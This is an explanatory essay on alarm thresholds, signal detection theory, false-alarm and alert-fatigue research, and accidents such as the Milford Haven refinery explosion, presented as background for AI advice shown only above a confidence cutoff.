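# Alarm thresholds, alert fatigue and the cry-wolf effect as precedents for AI advice shown only above a confidence cutoff

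## How an alarm threshold trades missed events against false alarms

An alarm turns a measurement into a yes-or-no signal. A smoke detector measures particles in the air, a hospital monitor measures a patient's heart rate, and each sounds when its reading reaches a fixed level called the threshold. Safe and dangerous situations often produce similar readings, so any threshold leads to some errors. Lowering it catches more real events but causes more false alarms, while raising it does the reverse. Engineers and psychologists have had a mathematical theory of this choice since the 1950s. They have also had to consider how people respond to alarms, because those who hear many false ones may stop acting on the true ones.

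Designers of AI advice now face a similar choice. Many AI systems that help people make decisions, such as whether a scan shows cancer or a loan is sound, can attach a confidence score to each recommendation. In gated advice, the system shows a recommendation only when its score passes an advice cutoff, and otherwise leaves the person to decide alone. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, use the broader term "AI abstention" for any system that advises selectively, whatever rule it uses. Gated advice is the simple case in which the rule is a single number. The paper distinguishes the rule itself from the user's side of abstention, which includes both what designers tell users about the rule and how users experience a system that sometimes gives no advice.

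A low advice cutoff shows the person more recommendations, including wrong ones, while a high cutoff withholds some that would have helped. An alarm's score measures the evidence that an event is present, whereas an AI's confidence estimates how likely its recommendation is to be right, whatever it recommends. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore sets the switch from the person's judgement to the model's at the confidence level where the two would be equally accurate. This rule has no exact equivalent for a smoke detector.

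### Scores that overlap

Signal detection theory began as mathematics for picking out signals in noisy communication channels, and psychologists adopted it to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. *Signal Detection Theory*, by the New York University psychologist Michael Landy, introduces it with a foggy street at night, where you hear what may be footsteps and see what may be a figure. Together, these impressions are evidence, of a certain strength, that somebody is there. The evidence tends to be stronger when somebody is there, but it varies from night to night, and an empty street sometimes produces stronger evidence than an occupied one.

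Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the overlap using eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their invented figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes give readings from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 must therefore be diseased, but a reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, however careful the doctor is. The doctor can choose a threshold, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased.

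The standard version of the theory assumes that the scores of events and non-events follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread. The distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is written d′ and pronounced "d prime". When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless for telling events from non-events, and the overlap shrinks as d′ grows.

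With a fixed threshold, every case has one of four outcomes. If an event is present, the alarm either fires (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If no event is present, it either fires (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real events for which the alarm fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it fires, which equals one minus specificity in medical terms. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Getting more hits at the same false-alarm rate requires a detector with a larger d′.

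Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammography. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer is at least 5% might have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% might raise those rates to 95% and 50%. The radiologist would then find 15 more of every 100 cancers, but would also order needless tests for 30 more of every 100 healthy women. The difference between the two rates' positions on the normal curve, called d′, is about 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, so the radiologist's ability to detect cancer is practically the same at both.

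Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With normal curves, d′ = 2 corresponds to an area of about 0.92. Because the area summarises performance across all thresholds, it doesn't show how the detector will perform at the one in use.

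If nobody sets a threshold, it varies from person to person. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent 149 metal specimens around 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with an electrical method. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some of the spread came from skill, which differed a great deal between bases, but Swets and colleagues also take it as evidence that nothing controlled the threshold each technician used.

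### A worked example

Suppose a detector with d′ = 2 scores 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real events. The base rate, or share of cases that are real events, is 2%. The scores have a mean of 0 for the 980 non-events and 2 for the 20 events, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

A threshold of 1 lies one standard deviation below the average event. About 84% of a normal curve lies above that point, so the alarm catches about 17 of the 20 events. The same threshold lies one standard deviation above the average non-event. About 16% of a normal curve lies above that point, so the 980 non-events produce about 156 false alarms. Repeating the calculation for higher thresholds gives this table, with counts rounded and percentages calculated before rounding.

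| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of an event when the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 156 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 31% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 17 | 1 | 71% | 1.7% |

The fifth column is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that an alarm signals a real event. This figure matters most to the person who hears the alarm, because they don't know whether the case is an event. At a threshold of 1, the detector raises an alarm for 16% of non-events (its false-alarm rate), yet 90% of its alarms are false.

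### Why most alarms for rare events are false

With p for the base rate, the formula for the PPV is Bayes' theorem:

PPV = (hit rate × p) / (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The top line counts true alarms and the bottom line counts all alarms. When p is small, almost all cases are non-events, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. For true alarms to outnumber false ones, the hit rate must be more than (1 − p)/p times the false-alarm rate. That factor is 1 at a base rate of one half, 49 at 2%, and 999 at one in 1,000.

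Laboratory studies often use base rates far higher than those in real settings, which raises the PPV of their alarms. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), volunteers did a simulated factory task in which half the products were faulty. The better warning system had a d′ of 2.6 and a PPV of 90%. If the same system, with the same threshold, were used in a factory where 2% of products are faulty, the formula gives a PPV of about 16%. Where one product in 1,000 is faulty, it gives less than 1%.

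*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings would precede one, even though designers had built systems with high hit rates and low false-alarm rates. Swets and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each real bomb, which implies that roughly one bag in 95 million contained a bomb.

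A better detector helps, but it has to be much better. If the event occurs once in 1,000 cases, catching 84% of events, as at the threshold of 1 in the table, with half the alarms true requires a d′ of about 4.1, a little over twice the separation in the worked example. A designer who can't get better sensors can adjust only the threshold.

### The threshold that costs least

A high PPV is easy to get by setting the threshold so high that the alarm almost never fires. Whether that is sensible depends on what the two kinds of error cost. The general answer goes back to a paper of 1954 by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and Swets and colleagues recommend it for diagnosis of every kind. It works through the likelihood ratio of a score, meaning how many times more often that score turns up among events than among non-events. Total cost is lowest when the alarm fires at every score whose likelihood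 ratio is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

The best threshold depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a correct silence, and how much worse a miss is than a hit. It rises when events are rarer and falls when misses are worse. Landy converts this threshold from a likelihood ratio to a score with the formula d′/2 + ln(likelihood ratio)/d′.

In the worked example (1 − p)/p is 49. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio is 49 and the best threshold is about 2.9. At that setting the alarm makes about 18 errors in 1,000 cases, counting both misses and false alarms. A device that never fired would make 20, so the alarm is hardly worth installing if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold falls to about 1.8. If it is a hundred times as bad, the best threshold falls to about 0.6, where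 the alarm catches 18 of the 20 events but sounds falsely about 255 times. Its PPV is then only 7%, even though the formula gives this as the best threshold.

In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), the evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the same reasoning to explain why anxiety, pain and vomiting so often occur without real danger. Suppose a person hears a noise that may be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equal to 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms, and that this is normal. But the 99% holds only for noises right at the 1% mark. Louder and nearer noises are more likely to be a lion, so they lower the overall share of false alarms, as in the worked example, where a miss was also a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. This doesn't undermine his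 main point that a good system raises mostly false alarms when responding does little harm and failing to respond is disastrous.

Industry often follows this principle without calculating where the threshold should be. Wiczorek and Meyer describe a "fail-safe approach", common wherever safety is at stake, in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few events as possible. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms. This amounts to treating false alarms as harmless, but a single aircraft that responds to a wind-shear warning by circling before it lands can put a busy airport's controllers under extra strain for hours.

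People who set thresholds by judgement do not do much better. Landy notes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face a conflict: missing a bomb or tumour would be terrible, which argues for a low threshold, but bombs and tumours are rare, which argues for a high one. In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues told volunteers the fault rate and the payoffs, then let them adjust a fault detector's threshold. No group reached the best setting. Volunteers who also saw predictive values, the chance of a fault given an alarm and given silence, came closest. Those who instead saw hit rates and false-alarm rates, the figures a detector's specification normally gives, did less well.

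### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every hit as an event dealt with, although someone still has to act on the alarm. This assumes that people respond to each alarm the same way, however many false alarms came before it.

Assuming that people answer every alarm would be harmless if they were perfectly rational. According to Botzer and colleagues, responding to an alarm is worthwhile when the PPV exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the PPV must exceed about 9%. The best threshold for that ratio gives a PPV of about 25%, so a person who weighed the harms as the designer did and knew the PPV would answer every alarm. The assumption fails when the person weighs the harms differently, for instance because the engineer considers an interruption trivial and the nurse finds it maddening,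 or when the person goes by recent experience and has lately met only false alarms. The loss can be large enough that lowering the threshold to catch more events leaves staff dealing with fewer. If they act on every alarm at a threshold of 2 in the table but only half of them at a threshold of 1, they deal with 10 events at the higher threshold and about 8 at the lower one.

Compliance means acting when the alarm fires, and reliance means taking no precaution while it is silent. Wiczorek and Meyer measure both as shifts in a person's own threshold. In their factory task, someone who complies accepts weaker evidence of a fault when the cue is red, and someone who relies on the system demands stronger evidence when it is green. Raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 3 in the table lifts the PPV from 10% to 71%, so people have much more reason to comply with the alarm. It also raises the chance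 of an event during silence from 0.4% to 1.7%, close to the 2% chance without the detector. Silence is then nearly uninformative, and a person who still relies on it is taking a risk.

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less, or more slowly, to an alarm because earlier alarms were false. The standard concern is cockpit warnings, and Swets and colleagues write that officials had asked whether one true warning in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. A pilot might check 19 warnings of an approaching aircraft, find nothing each time, and then hesitate over the twentieth.

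Alert fatigue has no settled definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a survey of the medical literature, found that many publications describe it only loosely, with repeated mentions of too many alarms, dulled attention and slow responses. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, a protocol for a trial in intensive care, adopts one current definition, in which "alerts consuming too much time and mental energy" lead people to override relevant alerts along with the rest. The useful part of these definitions is that people respond less because alerts are many or keep repeating, whether or not the alerts are true.

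Doctors may ignore even a correct alert when it is repeated. A reminder that a patient is due a flu vaccine is still correct the fourth time if the patient has not had it, but by then the doctor may click it away without reading. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined similar reminders among 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. Because the study compared different clinicians, other differences among them may explain part of these results. Ancker and colleagues also used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, which they consider often equivalent to false alarms,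 so their figures do not cleanly separate fatigue from the cry-wolf effect. Timing can also lead clinicians to dismiss alerts. Those interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

More accurate alarms would fix the cry-wolf effect even if their number stayed the same, but alert fatigue would persist until there were fewer alarms. Raising a threshold makes alarms both fewer and more accurate, so evidence from real workplaces is hard to interpret. In the worked example, a hospital that raised its threshold from 1 to 2 would cut its alarms from about 172 to 32 and triple the share that are true. If the nurses then responded more often, that alone wouldn't show whether they had been responding less because too many alarms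 were false or because there were too many alarms.

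## Experiments and field records on whether false alarms make people stop responding

Laboratory experiments can separate these two explanations, because the experimenter decides how many alarms sound and what share of them are true. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published an early series of such experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with something unpleasant, typically an electric shock, called it off, and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. In more complicated experiments, he varied the pacing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, gave volunteers a way to protect themselves, put them under time pressure, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why earlier alarms had been false.

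People can become less afraid of an alarm and still act on it. For example, someone who no longer panics at a fire alarm may still walk to the exit. Most later experimenters therefore counted or timed responses.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with coloured lights and the alarm sounds of civil aircraft cockpits. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. When 75% of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about 75% of them. The other 10% or so answered all or none.

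Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Answering every alarm is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 for true alarms answered, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for false alarms ignored). If only 25% are true, ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, and matching is again right 62.5% of the time.

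The alarms also differed in urgency, from a green light with a mild sound to a red light with an insistent one. In the doctoral dissertation on the 138 students, Bliss (1993) found that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly. The urgency was simulated, and the students did not expect a crash.

Response speed drops in a similar way. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), people mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, and were clearly slower when only 25% were.

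Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarms and looked at each person's behaviour. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They used mental arithmetic to order chemicals while containers of finished product arrived about six times a minute, each with a green or red light from an automatic quality check. Students could let a container pass or send it for rework, but could not test the product themselves. They earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. The quality check always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers changed only the share of products that were faulty, so that from 10% to 90% of the red lights were true. Each student worked with one version, practised on 100 containers with feedback,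 and then saw the exact figures for their system.

The last column of the table gives the response rates of students who responded to some red lights and ignored others. The three columns before it can be calculated from the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| Red lights that were true | Faulty products | Red lights per 100 products | Lights of either colour that were right | Red lights answered by students who answered only some |
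|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 42 | 61% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 47 | 64% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 53 | 67% | 66% |
| 70% | 54% | 62 | 71% | 84% |
| 90% | 82% | 73 | 76% | no such students |

In the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of red lights when 10% were true, and nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. Individuals differed widely at the lower levels, though the averages looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students whose red lights were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, three answered practically all, and 16 answered some, tending to answer a larger share than were true.

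These results help distinguish the cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue. The students who saw the fewest red lights answered the smallest share of them, and those who saw the most answered nearly all, so the number of alarms can't have made people ignore them. But two 13-minute blocks are too short to show how a nurse would respond to alarms after a year of twelve-hour shifts.

Ignoring the alarms was also often sensible. When a miss and a needless check carry equal penalties, an alarm is worth answering only if its PPV is above 50%, so a student who ignored red lights that were false 90% of the time scored better than one who obeyed them. Students with the less accurate systems also completed more of the arithmetic. The same behaviour would be a serious mistake where a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a needless check. Laboratory studies of the cry-wolf effect rarely recreate such stakes,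 so they can't show whether people would still ignore the alarms.

### Whether false alarms also spoil the silence

In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer argued that compliance should depend on an alarm's PPV, which false alarms reduce. He argued that reliance should depend on its negative predictive value (NPV), the chance that all is well when the alarm is quiet, which misses reduce. If people behaved this way, false alarms would lower only compliance, and misses would lower only reliance.

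Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction in 2007. Their 32 students did a tracking task while an automatic aid helped them watch another system for faults. Some aids erred mainly by raising false alarms and others mainly by missing faults. Misses lowered only reliance, as Meyer's argument implies. False alarms lowered both reliance and compliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did.

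A likely reason is that false alarms are conspicuous. Everybody who answers one finds out that it was false, whereas someone busy with another task may not notice a miss. People may also form a single opinion of a device, so that a run of false alarms makes them doubt its silence too, even though silence is most reliable from a system that sounds at the slightest sign of trouble. Wiczorek and Meyer reported a result that fits this explanation. The more their volunteers trusted a warning system after training, the more they later relied on its green cues, but trust did not predict whether they followed the red ones.

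False alarms do not always make people distrust the all-clear signal too. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment, students overrode fewer than 10% of green lights in every version except the one where only 41% of green lights were right. The rate stayed below 10% even when nine out of ten red lights were false. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that compliance rose with PPV and reliance with NPV. In his own experiment, 125 people searched images for threats while doing a tracking task, and they adjusted to PPV and NPV independently.

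The students in the plant could see only the light, so someone who doubted a green light could only guess. Distrust might show more readily where people can watch the gauges themselves. But Schuler's participants could check, and they still kept compliance and reliance separate, so this can't be the whole explanation. Meyer's distinction is roughly right, but a designer who lowers a threshold so that people can rely on the absence of an alarm should not count on the full benefit.

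### An aid that is worse than none

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon examined how inaccurate an aid can be before people would do better without it. They collected experiments in which people worked both with and without an imperfect aid, could see all the raw information it used, and had met its errors in training or at least knew that it made them. For each experiment they compared the gain or loss from the aid with its reliability, meaning the percentage of all its outputs that were right. The gain disappeared at a reliability of about 70%, and below that people did worse with the aid than without it.

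Researchers and designers often cite this figure as a minimum standard, but it is a rough estimate. In *Separation Management* (2012), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues re-estimated it for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a more formal method. From 12 studies, they put the break-even point at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They also looked for a break-even hit rate, false-alarm rate and PPV, but found no statistically reliable relationship between any of these and the aid's benefit.

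Reliability also counts correct silences, which creates another difficulty. The administration wanted to know whether Conflict Probe, a tool that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to give to more controllers. Most pairs of aircraft never come close, so almost any tool can be correctly silent an enormous number of times. Conflict Probe's reliability was above Rein and colleagues' confidence interval when they counted a large set of these silences, and below it when they counted none. The detector in the previous section's worked example has the same problem. At a threshold of 1 it is right in 84% of cases, well above 70%, although 90% of its alarms are false.

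The chemical plant experiment also shows this. Across the five versions in the table, the share of lights that were right rose only from 61% to 76%, while the share of alarms that students answered rose from about one in six to nearly all. The students were responding to the PPV, and differences in PPV barely show up in the overall percentage of correct lights.

The break-even point must also depend on how well people do alone. Wiczorek and Meyer gave half of their 80 students a weak warning system that was right 70% of the time. Without help the students had a d′ of about 1.8, which means being right roughly 80% of the time when good and faulty products are equally common. With the weak system their d′ dropped to 1.6. They would have done best to ignore the system, because they were more accurate than it was, but they didn't.

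### Feedback, trust and graded alarms

The stronger system in that experiment, with a d′ of 2.6 and a PPV of 90%, had the opposite problem. Students who used it without feedback reached a d′ of only 2.0, which did not differ reliably from their score without the system. When the screen showed after each decision whether it was right, students reached 2.5, because they followed the red cues more and relied on the green cues twice as much. Feedback did not help students who used the weak system.

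People can respond too little even to an alarm that is nearly always correct, and the cry-wolf effect can't explain this. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to be the reason, but the students' confidence in their own judgement predicted neither their use of the system nor their results. Feedback did not raise their trust in the system either. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest, but did not test, that people treat an aid as a colleague: they feel they should take some of its advice even if it is poor, and contribute something themselves even if it is good. If this is right, raising the threshold until false alarms are rare will still not produce full compliance.

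Another remedy is to make the alarm more informative. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which give the operator one of several signals depending on how likely an event is. Their volunteers did a tracking task and also judged whether sets of numbers came from a normal or an abnormal source. A warning system indicated the likelihood by colour or by a synthetic voice. The graded alarms could improve performance and help people divide their attention, and they did not necessarily add to the workload.

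Suppose the alarm with a threshold of 1 in the worked example were graded, showing red at scores of 2 or more and amber between 1 and 2. It would give about 32 red alarms, of which 31% would be true, and about 140 amber ones, of which 5% would be true. A red alarm is more likely to be true than the single alarm it replaces, so people have better reason to answer it. An amber alarm is less likely to be true, but the amber alarms include about seven of the twenty events. If the staff ignore amber altogether, the hospital has in effect raised its threshold to 2, so grading helps only if they look into amber alarms when they have time.

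Some evidence suggests that people do treat the grades differently. Wiczorek and Meyer cite an experiment in which users followed the high-likelihood alerts and did the task themselves when the alert was weak. They also suggest a more advanced design, in which the system acts alone when it is certain and otherwise calls on the operator. In a driving simulator, Lee and colleagues (2004) found that graded collision alerts led to fewer inappropriate reactions to unneeded warnings than a single alert did, and drivers trusted them more. The gains are not always large. When Schuler told people how likely an alert was to be right, they settled into a way of using the aid only slightly faster than people who had to learn this from experience. Graded alarms restore the response to the strongest alarms, but whether they restore it overall depends on what happens to the weak ones.

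### Air traffic, roads and tornadoes

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined recordings of nearly 500 alerts from Conflict Alert, the system that warns American controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close within the next two or three minutes. Almost half of the alerts were false, and the share varied considerably between control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often turned an aircraft before the alert went off.

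So the controllers were mostly telling true alerts from false ones, which the students in the chemical plant had no way to do. Comparing centres can't rule out other differences between them, such as busier airspace or more experienced staff, but a strong cry-wolf effect should have shown up.

Controllers still dislike false alerts. According to Rein and colleagues, they generally thought that Conflict Probe, the tool that looks further ahead, produced an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts. At the time it appeared only on a secondary screen, and the worry was that moving it to the main radar display would distract controllers. Alerts can do harm by taking up attention even if everyone keeps responding to the true ones.

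The evidence on drivers is more mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam clips and asked them to react as soon as they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every clip contained a hazard and no beep was false. Beeps made the drivers faster, even when they sounded a tenth of a second after the hazard began to develop. In the second, with 48 other drivers, only half of the clips contained a hazard and some beeps were false. The presence or absence of a beep was right in 80% of clips for one group and in 50%, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them.

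An alarm that is true 80% of the time would have persuaded nearly everyone in the chemical plant. But the drivers could see the road and were already right in about 93% of cases, so they lost little by ignoring the beeps. Song and Wolfe acknowledge that performance this high may have left no room for a warning to help, and that a distracted driver might benefit more. They also note that their participants heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, whereas several simulator studies that found drivers undisturbed by false alarms had used eight or fewer. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number before they stop listening. Nobody has tested this directly, and in their data the effect of the number of false alarms is hard to separate from the effect of the change in how often hazards appeared.

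On real roads, collision warnings seem to work although very few of them precede a collision. Song and Wolfe review studies of police crash reports, which found that cars with forward collision warning crash less. An on-road study found that the warnings made drivers respond faster when they got too near the car in front, but also that drivers with the system tended to follow more closely. The warnings had not lost their credibility, and drivers may have followed more closely because they relied on them.

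The US National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each of its tornado warnings, so researchers can calculate the share of false warnings for each area. Simmons and Sutter (2009) did this for tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, after allowing for other influences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties, without observing anyone's behaviour, that people had stopped taking shelter.

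Researchers who asked residents what they did have come to different conclusions. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 people and found that those in counties with more false warnings were less likely to have taken protective action, which agrees with Simmons and Sutter. But people's impression of how many warnings were false did not match the official figure for their county or predict what they did, which is odd if the effect works through a loss of trust. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's false warnings and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

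One reason for the disagreement may be that residents and forecasters define false alarms differently. A warning may cover an area much larger than a tornado's path, so a family who shelters and sees only rain may never know whether one touched down ten miles away, and may not count the warning as a mistake if it did. Surveys also depend on what people say they did or would do, and casualty figures depend on much besides sheltering. A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) states that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at prompting early action over time, and that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism.

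If people respond less as false alarms accumulate, forecasters should set a higher threshold for weather warnings than the standard cost calculation gives. That calculation assumes everyone complies, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, by Roulston and Smith, revises it so that the share of people who comply depends on the threshold. Starting from the threshold that would be best under full compliance, a small increase would barely raise expected costs if compliance stayed the same, and it leads more people to comply. How much higher the threshold should be depends on the size of the false-alarm effect, on which the tornado studies disagree.

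### The chance to check

The clearest difference between the controllers and the students in the chemical plant is that controllers can look at the radar. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of such access in their remaining three experiments, which brought the total to 256 participants. The task and the range of true alarms stayed the same, but the students could now call up the underlying data before deciding, which left less time for their other work. The cry-wolf effect became much smaller, and it stayed small when the researchers made checking take more work. Adding another task did change the pattern, so a heavy workload can interfere with the habit of checking.

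An earlier experiment by Bustamante (2005) supports this. Only 18% of the alarms his participants received were true, and with access to the underlying information they got better at telling true alarms from false ones. Schuler found in his pooled analysis that people check more as an aid gets less accurate. So an inaccurate alarm can prompt people to look when they are able to check it. Those who check and find nothing lose a few seconds, and they still look at the next true alarm.

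Some warnings leave no time to check whether they are real. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam whose warning siren has repeatedly gone off falsely. One resident told Nautilus, a science magazine, that if it sounded now she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, and that this was "probably not the right decision". A controller can sensibly check an alert by glancing at the radar, but a resident has no gauge to look at, and if the dam had failed, she would need those minutes to get to high ground.

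It also matters whether people can see the reason for an alarm. Lees and Lee (2007) distinguish false alarms, which seem to have no cause, such as a warning on an empty road, from unnecessary ones, where the driver can see why the system reacted even though no danger followed, such as a warning about a car that brakes ahead and then turns off. Drivers keep complying much more with a system that gives unnecessary warnings than with one that gives false ones. This probably helps the controllers too, since two aircraft on converging courses are a visible reason for an alert even if they would have passed safely. It may also be why simulator studies, which use continuous traffic, have found more tolerance than Song and Wolfe did with separate clips.

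Even expert controllers can lose the chance to check alerts. Controllers often work in pairs, with one at the radar and the other at the secondary screen where Conflict Probe appeared. Rein and colleagues note that a controller handling a sector alone is likely to look at the secondary screen very little or not at all, especially in heavy traffic.

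## Two accidents: too many alarms at Milford Haven, a warning inhibited at Guam

On 24 July 1994 two operators at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, could not check their alarms because the alarms came faster than anyone could read them. Three years later a Boeing 747 flew into a hill on the Pacific island of Guam. A warning system covered that hill, but the US aviation authority had switched it off for almost the whole area because it gave too many false alarms.

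### Five hours of alarms

The accident at Milford Haven began when lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil and upset the units it supplied. During the morning, staff shut down all of those units except the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and gases. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracking unit's vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in, the vessel overfilled, and its relief valves sent the excess towards the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas.

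A drum on the line to the flare catches any liquid. The refinery had modified the drum's pumps without assessing the consequences, and the pumps could no longer empty it fast enough. The drum filled, liquid surged into an outlet pipe built for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system could raise about 2,040 different alarms, and engineers had given 87% of them high priority, although many were only informational. If the 275 alarms had the same mix, about 239 were high priority, so the priority label was almost no help in choosing what to read first. The operators missed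 an alarm indicating that the level in the flare drum was too high.

Many of these alarms were probably correct. A plant recovering from a storm has hundreds of readings outside their normal limits, and one fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Whether such alarms count as true depends on what they are meant to detect. Their PPV may have been close to 100% for detecting that a reading had passed its limit, but it was far lower for detecting that the operator had to act immediately.

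Neither the cry-wolf effect nor alert fatigue is needed to explain the missed alarm. Suppose both operators had trusted every alarm and dealt with each in ten seconds, which is hardly enough to read it and find the right display. Each would have handled 66 in eleven minutes, and together they would have got through fewer than half. They may also have grown weary, since alarms had bombarded the staff for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*

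It is much harder to say whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. HSE's short official summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excess of alarms among several failures. The screens gave no overview of the process, the plant and its instruments were poorly maintained, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An operator who noticed the drum alarm would still have had to work out why the drum was filling, using a control system that misreported the valve's position. Nobody knows how many crews at other refineries had handled similar alarm floods safely, because floods that end safely seldom lead to an official report.

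### How many alarms one person can handle

HSE's investigators recommended that operators be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest, and that a plant limit its alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, which quotes these recommendations, gives another, that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. So where a missed alarm could destroy the plant, engineers need an automatic shutdown or some other barrier as a backup.

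HSE then commissioned the consultancy Bransby Automation to survey control rooms in the chemical and power industries. Bransby and Jenkinson presented the results in *Alarming performance* (1998), and the full report concluded that the problems at the Texaco refinery were widespread and preventable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that operators in an HSE survey received about five alarms every ten minutes on average.

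In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British body whose members run industrial plants, published EEMUA 191, a guideline on alarm systems. It rates the long-term average number of alarms each operator receives in normal running.

| Average rate for one operator | Alarms per hour | Rating in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | over 60 | very likely to be unacceptable |
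| One every two minutes | 30 | likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | 12 | manageable |
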